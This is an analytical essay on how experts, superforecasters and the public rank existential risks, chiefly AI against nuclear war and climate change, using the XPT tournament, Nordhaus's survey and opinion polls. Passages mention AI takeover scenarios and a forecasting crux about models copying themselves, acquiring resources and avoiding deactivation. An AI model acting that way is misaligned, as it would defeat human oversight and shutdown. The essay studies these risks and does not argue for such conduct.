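One answer in Nordhaus's survey came much closer to the end of civilisation. Each participant gave a best guess and a high estimate, which they thought the true loss had only a one in ten chance of exceeding. For 6°C of warming by 2090, the largest high estimate was 100%, or the total destruction of the world economy. Because that answer assumes extremely fast warming, we would also need the chance of 6°C by 2090 to turn it into an estimate of overall climate risk.

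### Scientists and economists in 1994

Nordhaus's survey also shows how much an estimate can depend on the respondents' disciplines. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, fitted a curve to each group's average best guesses. The curves give these losses of world output.

| Group | 3°C by 2090 | 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13% | 38% |
| Environmental economists | 7% | 13% |
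| Other social scientists, mostly economists | 1.7% | 6% |

The natural scientists expected six to eight times as much damage as the social scientists in the bottom row. The two groups were even further apart on the chance of disaster, which Nordhaus defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world output. In a passage that Keen and colleagues quote, he wrote that the eight economists from outside environmental economics saw about one-thirtieth as much potential for calamity as the natural scientists. This factor of 30 fits better as a gap in the chance of a calamity than as a gap in expected damage. Keen and colleagues treat it as a gap in expected damage, which the group averages don't support.

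Only three natural scientists gave estimates, so one unusually worried person could have moved their average a lot. Schneider, a climatologist, was also one of Nordhaus's respondents, which gave him a stake in how people used the results. Still, all three natural scientists gave estimates well above most of the others.

Respondents disagreed partly about what counts as damage. Those who expected heavy losses tended to put more of them outside the national accounts, such as the loss of species. One economist said they didn't care about ants except as a source of drugs. Two people could therefore agree about what would happen to the world's forests and still report very different losses.

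The scientists' views also had less influence on Nordhaus's later work. When he tested his model against a range of damage estimates, he used an average that left out the three highest and three lowest answers. This is a normal precaution against outliers, but Roughgarden and Schneider point out that it removed the natural scientists' views altogether. A similar precaution in a survey of existential risk could remove the answers of a small field whose members all disagree with everyone else.

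### Why the estimates are missing

Some specialists dislike giving such numbers. One scientist in Nordhaus's climate survey declined to estimate the economic losses and marvelled that economists could derive them from a single global temperature. Williams and colleagues describe the nuclear field as cautious about assigning probabilities to unlikely catastrophes, and find this understandable given that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, researchers have relied on formal models, scenarios, war games and surveys, and judgemental forecasting would complement these. The field's most famous measure, the Doomsday Clock, shows danger as time left before midnight rather than as a probability.

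Governments have also sometimes preferred words to numbers. In 1961 the American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean the odds were favourable.

Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, though, because 110 nuclear specialists gave Williams and colleagues dozens of probabilities each. The most reluctant specialists probably ignored the invitation, but those who accepted gave no probability of extinction because the questionnaire had no question about it.

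Williams and colleagues chose 10 million deaths as their threshold partly because they thought nuclear policy experts discussed preventing any use of nuclear weapons much more than preventing the worst cases. That threshold looks low to an existential risk researcher, but it was already an extreme outcome for these experts. A diplomat negotiating a crisis hotline also has little need to know whether a war would kill 10 million people or everyone, since the hotline is worth having either way.

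Climate economists have a different purpose. Governments want to know how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, so that they can tax or regulate it. Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose using surveys of experts to set uncertain values in the models behind the official American estimate of that harm, and they trace similar efforts back to Nordhaus. A survey designed for this purpose naturally asks about income.

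Funding may also matter. Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on AI risk, paid for the 2024 nuclear survey. It also helped pay for the later analysis of the surveys that Tetlock ran in 1988 and 1997, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). The MacArthur Foundation and a centre at Ohio State University had supported the original work. If few other funders want estimates for extreme outcomes, the supply will depend on one community's interests. But Open Philanthropy's involvement doesn't explain the missing extinction figure, because a funder with its interests would presumably have welcomed one.

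Specialists may also consider extinction too unlikely to be worth estimating. Forecasters in the XPT noted that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands would probably not be targets. A specialist who agrees has little reason to write a paper putting the chance of extinction at one in a million. But the XPT's nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. They had agreed to join a tournament about existential risk, so they may have been unusually willing to take extinction seriously.

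The simplest explanation, and the one that best fits the record, is that most surveys of these specialists had other purposes and didn't ask about extinction. The shortage of estimates doesn't mean that they think the risk is zero.

### Would specialists rate their own threat higher?

If nuclear and climate specialists did answer, AI's lead could shrink or grow. They might rate their own threat as more likely because they know its history of false alarms and near misses, and some chose the subject because it frightened them. But they also know the safeguards and may have spent decades watching predicted disasters fail to happen, which could lower their estimates.

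The nuclear surveys give mixed evidence about which effect is stronger. In 1997 nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used within fifty years at 29%, and people without specialist training put it at 30%. In 2024 the specialists' estimate was five times the superforecasters' but half the public's, so whether specialists look alarmist depends on the comparison group. The specialists' estimates also did not vary significantly with years of experience, so there is little support for the idea that long study makes people steadily more worried or more relaxed.

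Williams and colleagues ran a more direct test. Specialists chose the regional conflict they knew best, and everyone estimated how likely each conflict was to be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one occurred.

| Conflict | Specialists who chose it | Other specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% |
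| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |

People tended to give slightly more weight to the conflict they specialized in, by a factor of 1.5 at most, and only the difference for Korea was too large to attribute to chance. This test is narrow because everyone in it worked on nuclear weapons. A nuclear specialist and a climate scientist might disagree much more about nuclear war than two nuclear specialists do about Korea.

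Research on nuclear winter raises the same selection problem as research on AI risk. One XPT team observed that most nuclear winter research seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control, and that it was hard to tell whether they began campaigning before or after their models gave frightening results.

Rough calculations show how far specialists might move Ord's estimates. Multiplying his 0.1% estimate for nuclear war by five, the gap between specialists and superforecasters in 2024, gives 0.5%. Multiplying his 0.1% estimate for climate change by 30, the gap between disciplines in 1994, gives 3%. Neither would reach his 10% for AI, although climate change would come close to his estimate for engineered pandemics. These multipliers come from questions about smaller disasters, so they are only a rough guide.

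The superforecasters' ranking is more vulnerable because they rated extinction from AI only about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. A fivefold rise in the nuclear estimate would bring the two almost level. But it would be unfair to compare a nuclear estimate from specialists with an AI estimate from generalists, because AI specialists might also give a higher estimate than generalists do.

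The missing estimates could also widen AI's lead. If nuclear specialists agreed with Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.005%, AI's lead over nuclear war in Ord's table would grow from 100-fold to 2,000-fold. The increase would reflect a lower estimate for nuclear war and would give no new reason to worry about AI.

### A survey that would allow a fair comparison

A better survey would draw equal random samples of AI, nuclear, pandemic and climate specialists from lists of recent publications, then ask them all the same questions about every threat. The Institute for Policy Integrity has shown that recruiting specialists from their publication records is practical. It invited 1,103 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, and 365 completed its survey.

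An invented example with three of the fields shows why every specialist should rate every threat. Suppose the specialists in each field rate their own field's threat four times as high as specialists in the other two fields do.

| Respondents | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 4% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear specialists | 1% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Climate specialists | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

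AI researchers rate AI as 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while nuclear specialists rate it as 1.25 times as dangerous. Climate specialists, who work on neither threat, put the ratio at 5. Dividing the AI researchers' estimate for AI (4%) by the nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear war (0.8%) also gives 5, because the two groups' exaggerations cancel out. Nobody could tell from the top row alone how much of AI's twentyfold lead came from asking AI researchers.

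The questions would need to cover several outcomes, such as 10 million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction, all by the same date. Respondents could then see if they had given extinction a higher probability than a smaller disaster. Half could answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", since the format changed the public's answers so much. The invitation should not mention extinction or AI, and respondents should be able to say that they have no meaningful number.

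The survey would also need a rule for disasters with more than one cause. A nuclear war that started with a faulty AI warning could count as an AI disaster or a nuclear one, and specialists in different fields might classify it differently. In 2024, the median nuclear specialist thought the risk of nuclear catastrophe would fall by a fifth if the five main nuclear powers agreed on how to assess AI in their command systems and paused its riskiest uses.

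Comparing the fields requires large samples because individual estimates vary widely. The middle half of the specialists' answers in 2024 implies a standard deviation slightly under one power of ten. If extinction estimates have a standard deviation of a full power of ten, two groups of 13 could differ by almost a factor of six through chance alone. With 200 people in each group, that falls to a factor of about 1.6. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 AI survey, getting 200 answers would require more than 1,300 invitations per field, and the team would still have to follow up with some of the people who didn't reply.

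The hardest part of getting matching estimates is deciding which specialists are equivalent. Most of the AI researchers in Grace's surveys work on AI itself, while the nuclear specialists in the 2024 survey study how to prevent nuclear war. An AI engineer may be most comparable to a warhead designer, and a nuclear policy expert to an AI safety researcher. A fair survey would recruit both kinds of specialist wherever a field has them and report their answers separately.

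## Does AI still rank first when experts and forecasters answer the same questions?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came closer to a fair comparison than surveys of single fields. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists from several fields and a large group of superforecasters the same questions about AI and nuclear war, and gave them months to debate. The superforecasters ranked AI first as a cause of human extinction by 2100, but nuclear war first as a cause of mass death.

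### Who took part

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to deal with each other's arguments. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Across the four stages, participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

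Every participant estimated the chance of extinction and the chance of a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from bad effects to the death of everyone.

The panel had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Institute classed 32 of the experts as specialists in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate change. Hadshar's introduction swaps the two totals, but the results table beneath it includes answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

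The organisers recruited experts by writing to research labs, university departments and think tanks, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. One notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Pay ranged from $2,000 to $10,000. The notice included an endorsement from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. An arms control specialist who had never used the term "existential risk" was less likely to see this notice or to feel that it was meant for them.

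About 500 people applied, and analysts chose the experts by their publications and work history. Karger calls this a convenience sample and says some of the experts were younger than people usually expect an expert to be. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk.

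Meetup-goers would have raised the AI experts' median the most if every one of them gave AI a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't attended a meetup. If they made up 42% of the AI experts, leaving them out would then lower the median to the answer that was originally at the 29th percentile. Among 30 AI experts, that is roughly the ninth-lowest answer instead of the fifteenth. The Forecasting Research Institute has put the anonymised forecasts online, so outside researchers can check how far apart those two answers are.

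Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, commented in the recruitment notice that Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament. He expected to fund later work on forecasting existential risk, and Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 follow-up on AI.

About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, leaving roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. The published medians for AI include 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so they probably count many people who left early. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the dropout was a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but that it probably had little effect on the final medians because the people who stayed hardly changed their answers.

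The high dropout rate may also be a sign that the experts who signed up were unusual. Superforecasters already forecast as a serious hobby, so a long tournament suited them, but it was a much stranger way for a nuclear or AI specialist with a full-time job to spend four months. The specialists who joined may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. If so, selection would have raised the experts' AI estimates more than their nuclear estimates, because nuclear war is a conventional worry.

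### Extinction or mass death?

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. In the right-hand column, AI experts estimate the risk from AI and nuclear experts estimate the risk from nuclear war.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that threat |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
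| Nuclear war kills more than 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% |

The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but only about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. They had few ties to effective altruism and still ranked AI first for extinction, which counts against the idea that AI comes first only because people in the AI safety field were asked.

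AI ranks first for both outcomes in the experts' column, but different people supplied the AI and nuclear figures, so the column doesn't show how any single group ranked the threats. For extinction, each set of specialists rated its own threat seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The nuclear figures also come from only about a dozen people, so one or two unusual answers could affect them.

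The superforecasters' order reverses because they thought an AI disaster was much more likely to leave no survivors. Dividing each extinction estimate by the matching catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to finish everyone off:

AI: 0.38% ÷ 2.13% = about 18%

nuclear war: 0.074% ÷ 4% = about 2%

The 2008 conference audience's answers showed the same pattern. According to Hadshar's summary of the XPT teams' arguments, some forecasters thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard even for an advanced AI, since millions of people live in remote places and it would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use up resources humans need, or make the environment uninhabitable for them. Either would affect even a remote island, which a nuclear war might spare.

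The teams also disagreed about whether anyone would give AI the power to do this. Those with low estimates expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it away from critical systems, while those with high estimates thought operators would hand over control anyway because AI would be so much more efficient than people. A sceptic of AI risk could accept that an AI catastrophe might be unusually deadly and still think it very unlikely to begin.

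The date matters as well. These are the superforecasters' medians for all three:

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI kills more than 10% | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war kills more than 10% | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. For 2050, they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear war to do so. They ranked nuclear war first for catastrophe at every date, though its lead over AI shrank from fiftyfold to less than twofold. These shifts fit their median date for an advanced AI system, which was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. Someone who expects such systems earlier would also have reason to expect AI to overtake nuclear war earlier.

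### The other threats

The main tournament included questions about pandemics and bioweapons, but not about the chance that pathogens would cause a catastrophe or extinction. Its funders worried about information hazards, the risk that public discussion would give somebody harmful ideas, so the Institute asked those questions only in a survey afterwards. In that survey, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, well below their estimate for nuclear war. Ord ranked engineered pandemics above nuclear war and second only to AI. Participants answered the pathogen questions only once, without the tournament's months of debate, so this comparison deserves less trust than the one between AI and nuclear war.

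The superforecasters' three leading causes of a catastrophe involving mass death by 2100 were nuclear war at 4%, AI at 2.13% and disease at 1.8%. The disease figure combines 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. These three estimates are much closer together than those in Ord's table.

The XPT doesn't show whether superforecasters rank AI above climate change. Nine climate specialists took part, but Hadshar's tables have no row for climate change. The superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the threats in the tables add up to about 0.47%. The remaining 0.53% isn't an estimate for climate change and everything else, because the median for the total and the medians for the parts can come from different people and need not add up.

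Experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and solar flares, at about 0.004%. Both groups could use historical data for these risks. They disagreed about AI and nuclear war, which require much more judgement to forecast. The agreement on natural disasters suggests that the experts weren't simply more worried about everything or worse at handling small probabilities, which Karger had considered as possible explanations.

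Participants also divided imaginary money and researchers between the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put another threat first only when dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. By the end of the tournament, they gave the most to nuclear risk in that case. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was neglected in existing spending. People may therefore give AI the largest share of extra money without considering it the most dangerous threat.

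### Rewarding forecasts for 2100

For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set aside money and promised bonuses for accuracy. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they actually believe. The Brier score, a common example, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes q but reports p adds this much to their expected penalty:

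extra penalty = (p − q)²

A ranking of extinction risks depends on differences like the one between 0.1% and 1%, but a payment based on the Brier score would give forecasters almost no reason to get these right, even if somebody could pay out in 2100. A forecaster who believes 60% but reports 50% worsens their expected score by 0.01. One who believes 0.1% but reports 1% worsens it by only 0.000081, about 120 times less, even though the forecast is ten times what they believe.

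For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts, with rewards for the closest predictions. To predict what a careful group will say, a person has to think through the evidence the group will use. Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-term questions. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third were rewarded based on what happened, and a third were rewarded for predicting the estimates of a group of superforecasters. The last two thirds were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first.

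But reciprocal scoring also rewards people for sharing the group's mistakes. Someone who notices a danger that everybody else has missed will earn more by predicting as if they hadn't. In any case, the rewards didn't apply directly to the percentages in the tables. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the Institute mainly reported people's own estimates, which carried no reward for the distant dates.

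The people who did best at reciprocal scoring were less worried about AI than the rest. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of the superforecasters, 16 people, gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of the domain experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all domain experts. The top superforecasters' 0.088% for AI is very close to the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave nuclear war. But high scorers tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction in general, so their own figure for nuclear war may have been lower too, which would leave AI clearly ahead.

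It is also unclear whether high scores measured skill at predicting the future. Superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have scored higher because they knew each other's opinions.

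*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of that risk would be, as we would expect if they spend much of their time among people who share their worry. Their own forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years, so we can learn little from the short-term questions about who is right.

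### Why did so few people change their minds?

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on the change, which may have come from the news at the time as much as from participants' arguments.

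The superforecasters' estimate fell slightly after they heard the experts' case. This weakens the claim that familiarity with the arguments explains the gap between the groups, but doesn't refute it, because the superforecasters heard the arguments in a poor form.

The two groups met only in the third stage, when many participants were already tired. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book to justify a number, and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Some participants said afterwards that written comments were a bad way to settle complicated disagreements and that they would have liked to talk.

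Karger and colleagues suggest that participants kept disagreeing because they looked for evidence that supported what they already thought. If they had weighed all the evidence carefully, months of discussion should have brought their views closer together. People have little reason to stop favoring evidence for their own views when the question concerns 2100, because they will never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong.

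In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a much smaller follow-up on AI alone, in which sceptical and concerned participants finished almost as far apart as they had started. Each side had 11 people. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts who had given low estimates in the XPT. The Institute found the concerned group by asking Open Philanthropy staff and members of the effective altruism community to recommend people who could argue that side well.

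The people they recommended started with a median estimate of 25% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. That is about eight times the XPT experts' 3% for extinction, which is a narrower outcome. The Institute had good reason to recruit this way because it wanted strong disagreement. But the 25% doesn't represent what AI experts think, and it shows how high an estimate can be when a funder and its community help choose the respondents.

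This time the participants had background reading, video calls and visits from outside experts. They also looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. Answering the best one would narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point by 2030. One crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from AI from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's starting estimate.

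The two sides agreed about more than these numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Karger concluded that the groups disagreed mostly about when AI would become dangerous. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group had in mind the arrival of humans, which was quick and disastrous for several other species.

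Over a thousand years, however, the risk from other threats also accumulates. If the XPT superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity reflects a constant yearly risk, the chance of at least one such war in a thousand years is about 41%. Such a war is less severe than the outcome the sceptics were considering, so the figures don't establish which threat is worse. But the sceptics' 30% for AI doesn't mean that they would rank AI first over that period.

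### Which forecasts came true?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups did badly on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
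|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance and the AI experts 24.6%. The experts were less wrong because they had expected faster progress. But experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where it made them more wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.6 million.

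In these examples, specialists expected more from the technology in their own field than generalists did, and they were closer to the truth only when the field moved quickly. AI is moving very quickly, which is a reason to give AI experts more weight on how capable AI will become, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether capable AI will kill people. The most and least worried participants made similar short-term forecasts about AI, which helps explain why accuracy so far has not correlated with views on existential risk.

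The test was also a poor way to judge forecasters who expected dramatic change. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that then didn't happen. Someone who always predicts no change can have an excellent record until the first disaster, and we couldn't tell from that record whether they would have seen it coming.

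The superforecasters' estimates of AI risk may depend partly on how fast they expected AI to improve. After the tournament, the Institute asked 78 of them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070. As Hadshar presents the results, their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was then 1%. The same people had given 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption, so their estimate seems to have more than quadrupled.

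But the later question, unlike the earlier one, asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. The full group of superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some of the apparent rise may come from counting other threats. The same problem applies to the AI experts' figures, which rose from 2% to 6%.

For catastrophe, a smaller change would alter the order. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at 2.13% and from nuclear war at 4%, so AI would rank first if they doubled their AI estimate and left the other unchanged. They finalized both estimates in October 2022, and a doubling seems plausible given the AI results of the following years.

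The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, and both figures look low now. Many of the estimates for 2030 concern events so rare that the outcomes will provide little evidence about who judged the risks correctly.

Karger said the XPT's dropout problem also led the Institute to give nuclear specialists a survey instead of asking them to spend four months on an online platform. The survey brought in far more specialists for the 2024 nuclear study, but that study covered only one threat, so it can't be used to rank AI against nuclear war.

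### How independent are the superforecasters?

The superforecasters matter here because they didn't choose a career in AI safety. Tetlock's earlier research had identified them through questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. But they did choose to join this tournament. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. If others stayed away for the same reason, the XPT's superforecasters were more worried about these risks than superforecasters in general.

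Karger saw a possible bias in the opposite direction, since the most worried experts may have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks instead of forecasting them. He doubted that this had much effect, because the XPT experts' estimates were close to those in earlier studies. But several of those studies had selection problems of their own, so the similarity is only mildly reassuring.

The organisers gave both groups background information that included earlier expert estimates where these existed. Karger names Ord's book as one of the reasons for the tournament. In the months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) published *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as an FHI technical report. These links may have affected which threats the organisers asked about and could have pulled the forecasts towards existing estimates.

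The superforecasters didn't copy Ord's table, since their estimate for AI was far lower and they moved engineered pandemics from second place to a distant third. But his numbers may still have anchored them. Someone who finds 10% absurd may answer 0.4% and feel very sceptical, but might have answered one in a million without seeing the 10%. In 2024 Karger said that the Institute had not yet tried showing superforecasters the familiar low-probability events that had made the public's estimates fall sharply. If superforecasters reacted in the same way, their estimates would be much lower, but the order would change only if their estimate for AI fell by a factor at least five times as large as their estimate for nuclear war did.

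The superforecasters also know one another, use the same forum to decide which projects to join, and in many cases share habits of thought. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the average of 88 estimates would be as reliable as the average of about nine independent ones. A shared tendency to expect little change could make all of them underestimate the risk from a new technology, but it would affect their estimates for nuclear weapons less, because those have existed since 1945. AI's real lead would then be larger than their estimates suggest.

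Other experienced forecasters have given higher estimates than the superforecasters' 0.38%. When Hadshar compared the sources, the Metaculus forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.9%, five times as high. Sempere's estimate was around 10%, despite his doubts about the field. These higher estimates may also reflect selection, because Metaculus users and Sempere's circle overlap with effective altruism more than a random group of forecasters would. Still, it would be a mistake to treat 0.38% as the estimate skilled forecasters would give without selection effects.

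## How do people outside these communities rank the threats?

Members of the public usually name nuclear war or climate change as the most likely cause of human extinction and put AI well below both. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens how likely each of nine causes was to end the human race and how concerned they were about each one. The radio station 98 Rock lists all nine likelihood figures in *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

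| Cause | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 56% | 53% |
| Climate change | 53% | 52% |
| Asteroid | 50% | 37% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked seventh by likelihood but fifth by concern, and it was the only threat that more people worried about than considered likely. AI will therefore rank higher in a poll about concern than in one about likelihood, even if the same people answer both.

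These answers shouldn't be read as forecasts. The likelihood question had no deadline, and a quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Before YouGov named any causes, only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, yet 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is inconsistent, because anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race is worried about its end. According to YouGov, mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

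### Picking the likeliest causes

Other polls ask people to choose between the threats. YouGov gave Americans a list of causes of extinction and asked them to pick up to three as the most likely, first for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and a month later for *The Rapture* (2025). YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports British answers to a similar question. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that publishes some of its polling on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked Americans in 2023 for the single most likely cause. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), it asked people in the UK to name three causes without showing them a list.

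| Poll | Question | First place | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Likeliest cause, from a list | Nuclear war, 42% | 4%, last of five named threats |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Up to three causes, from a list | Nuclear war, 55% | 17% |
| Rethink Priorities, UK, 2024 | Three causes in the next 100 years, no list | Climate change, 58% | 9% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Up to three causes, from a list | Nuclear war, 55% | 16%, fifth of 11 |
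| YouGov, US, September 2025 | Same question | Nuclear war, 51% | 12%, seventh of 11 |

The two British polls show that giving people a list of threats can change their answers considerably. Without a list, about half as many people mentioned AI, and climate change overtook nuclear war. The time frame may explain some of the difference, since only Rethink Priorities specified the next hundred years.

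A question that allows one answer also records only people's first choices. If every American thought nuclear war slightly likelier than AI and AI likelier than anything else, AI would get 0%. So the 4% figure shows that few people put AI first, but not how far behind everyone else put it. Letting people choose three causes helps, although someone who thinks nuclear war is a thousand times likelier than AI can still choose both.

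### Which members of the public?

The public's ranking also varies by party. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats chose climate change and 12% chose AI, while 12% of Republicans chose climate change and 18% chose AI. A sample that leans towards one party could therefore move AI past another threat, even if no one in it knows or cares about existential risk research.

Age had a smaller effect. Among people under 30, 21% chose AI, which put it third, just ahead of pandemics. Only 11% of people aged 65 and over chose it. AI didn't lead in any group that YouGov reported, whether by age, sex, race, party, income or region.

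People who use AI tools seem to worry about AI in particular. In the 2023 poll, YouGov found that 63% of people who used them at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. For nuclear weapons the shares were 70% and 69%. Dividing one ratio by the other, as for differential inflation, gives:

(63% ÷ 37%) ÷ (70% ÷ 69%) = about 1.7

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so 1.7 doesn't estimate how much selection inflates the AI risk in Ord's table. They do show that a sample can be unusually worried about AI without being unusually worried about nuclear war. Even among frequent users, more people were concerned about nuclear weapons than about AI.

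People who are more familiar with AI may worry about it more because using it gives them good reasons to, or because younger people both use it more and worry more. Older Americans were much less concerned about AI than younger ones, but the two groups were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war.

YouGov's respondents are also partly self-selected, because they volunteer for its panel. YouGov chooses and weights them to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and voting. People who join a panel that covers many topics probably aren't drawn by an interest in extinction, so this is a much weaker filter than the one at an AI safety summit.

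### A high number and a low rank

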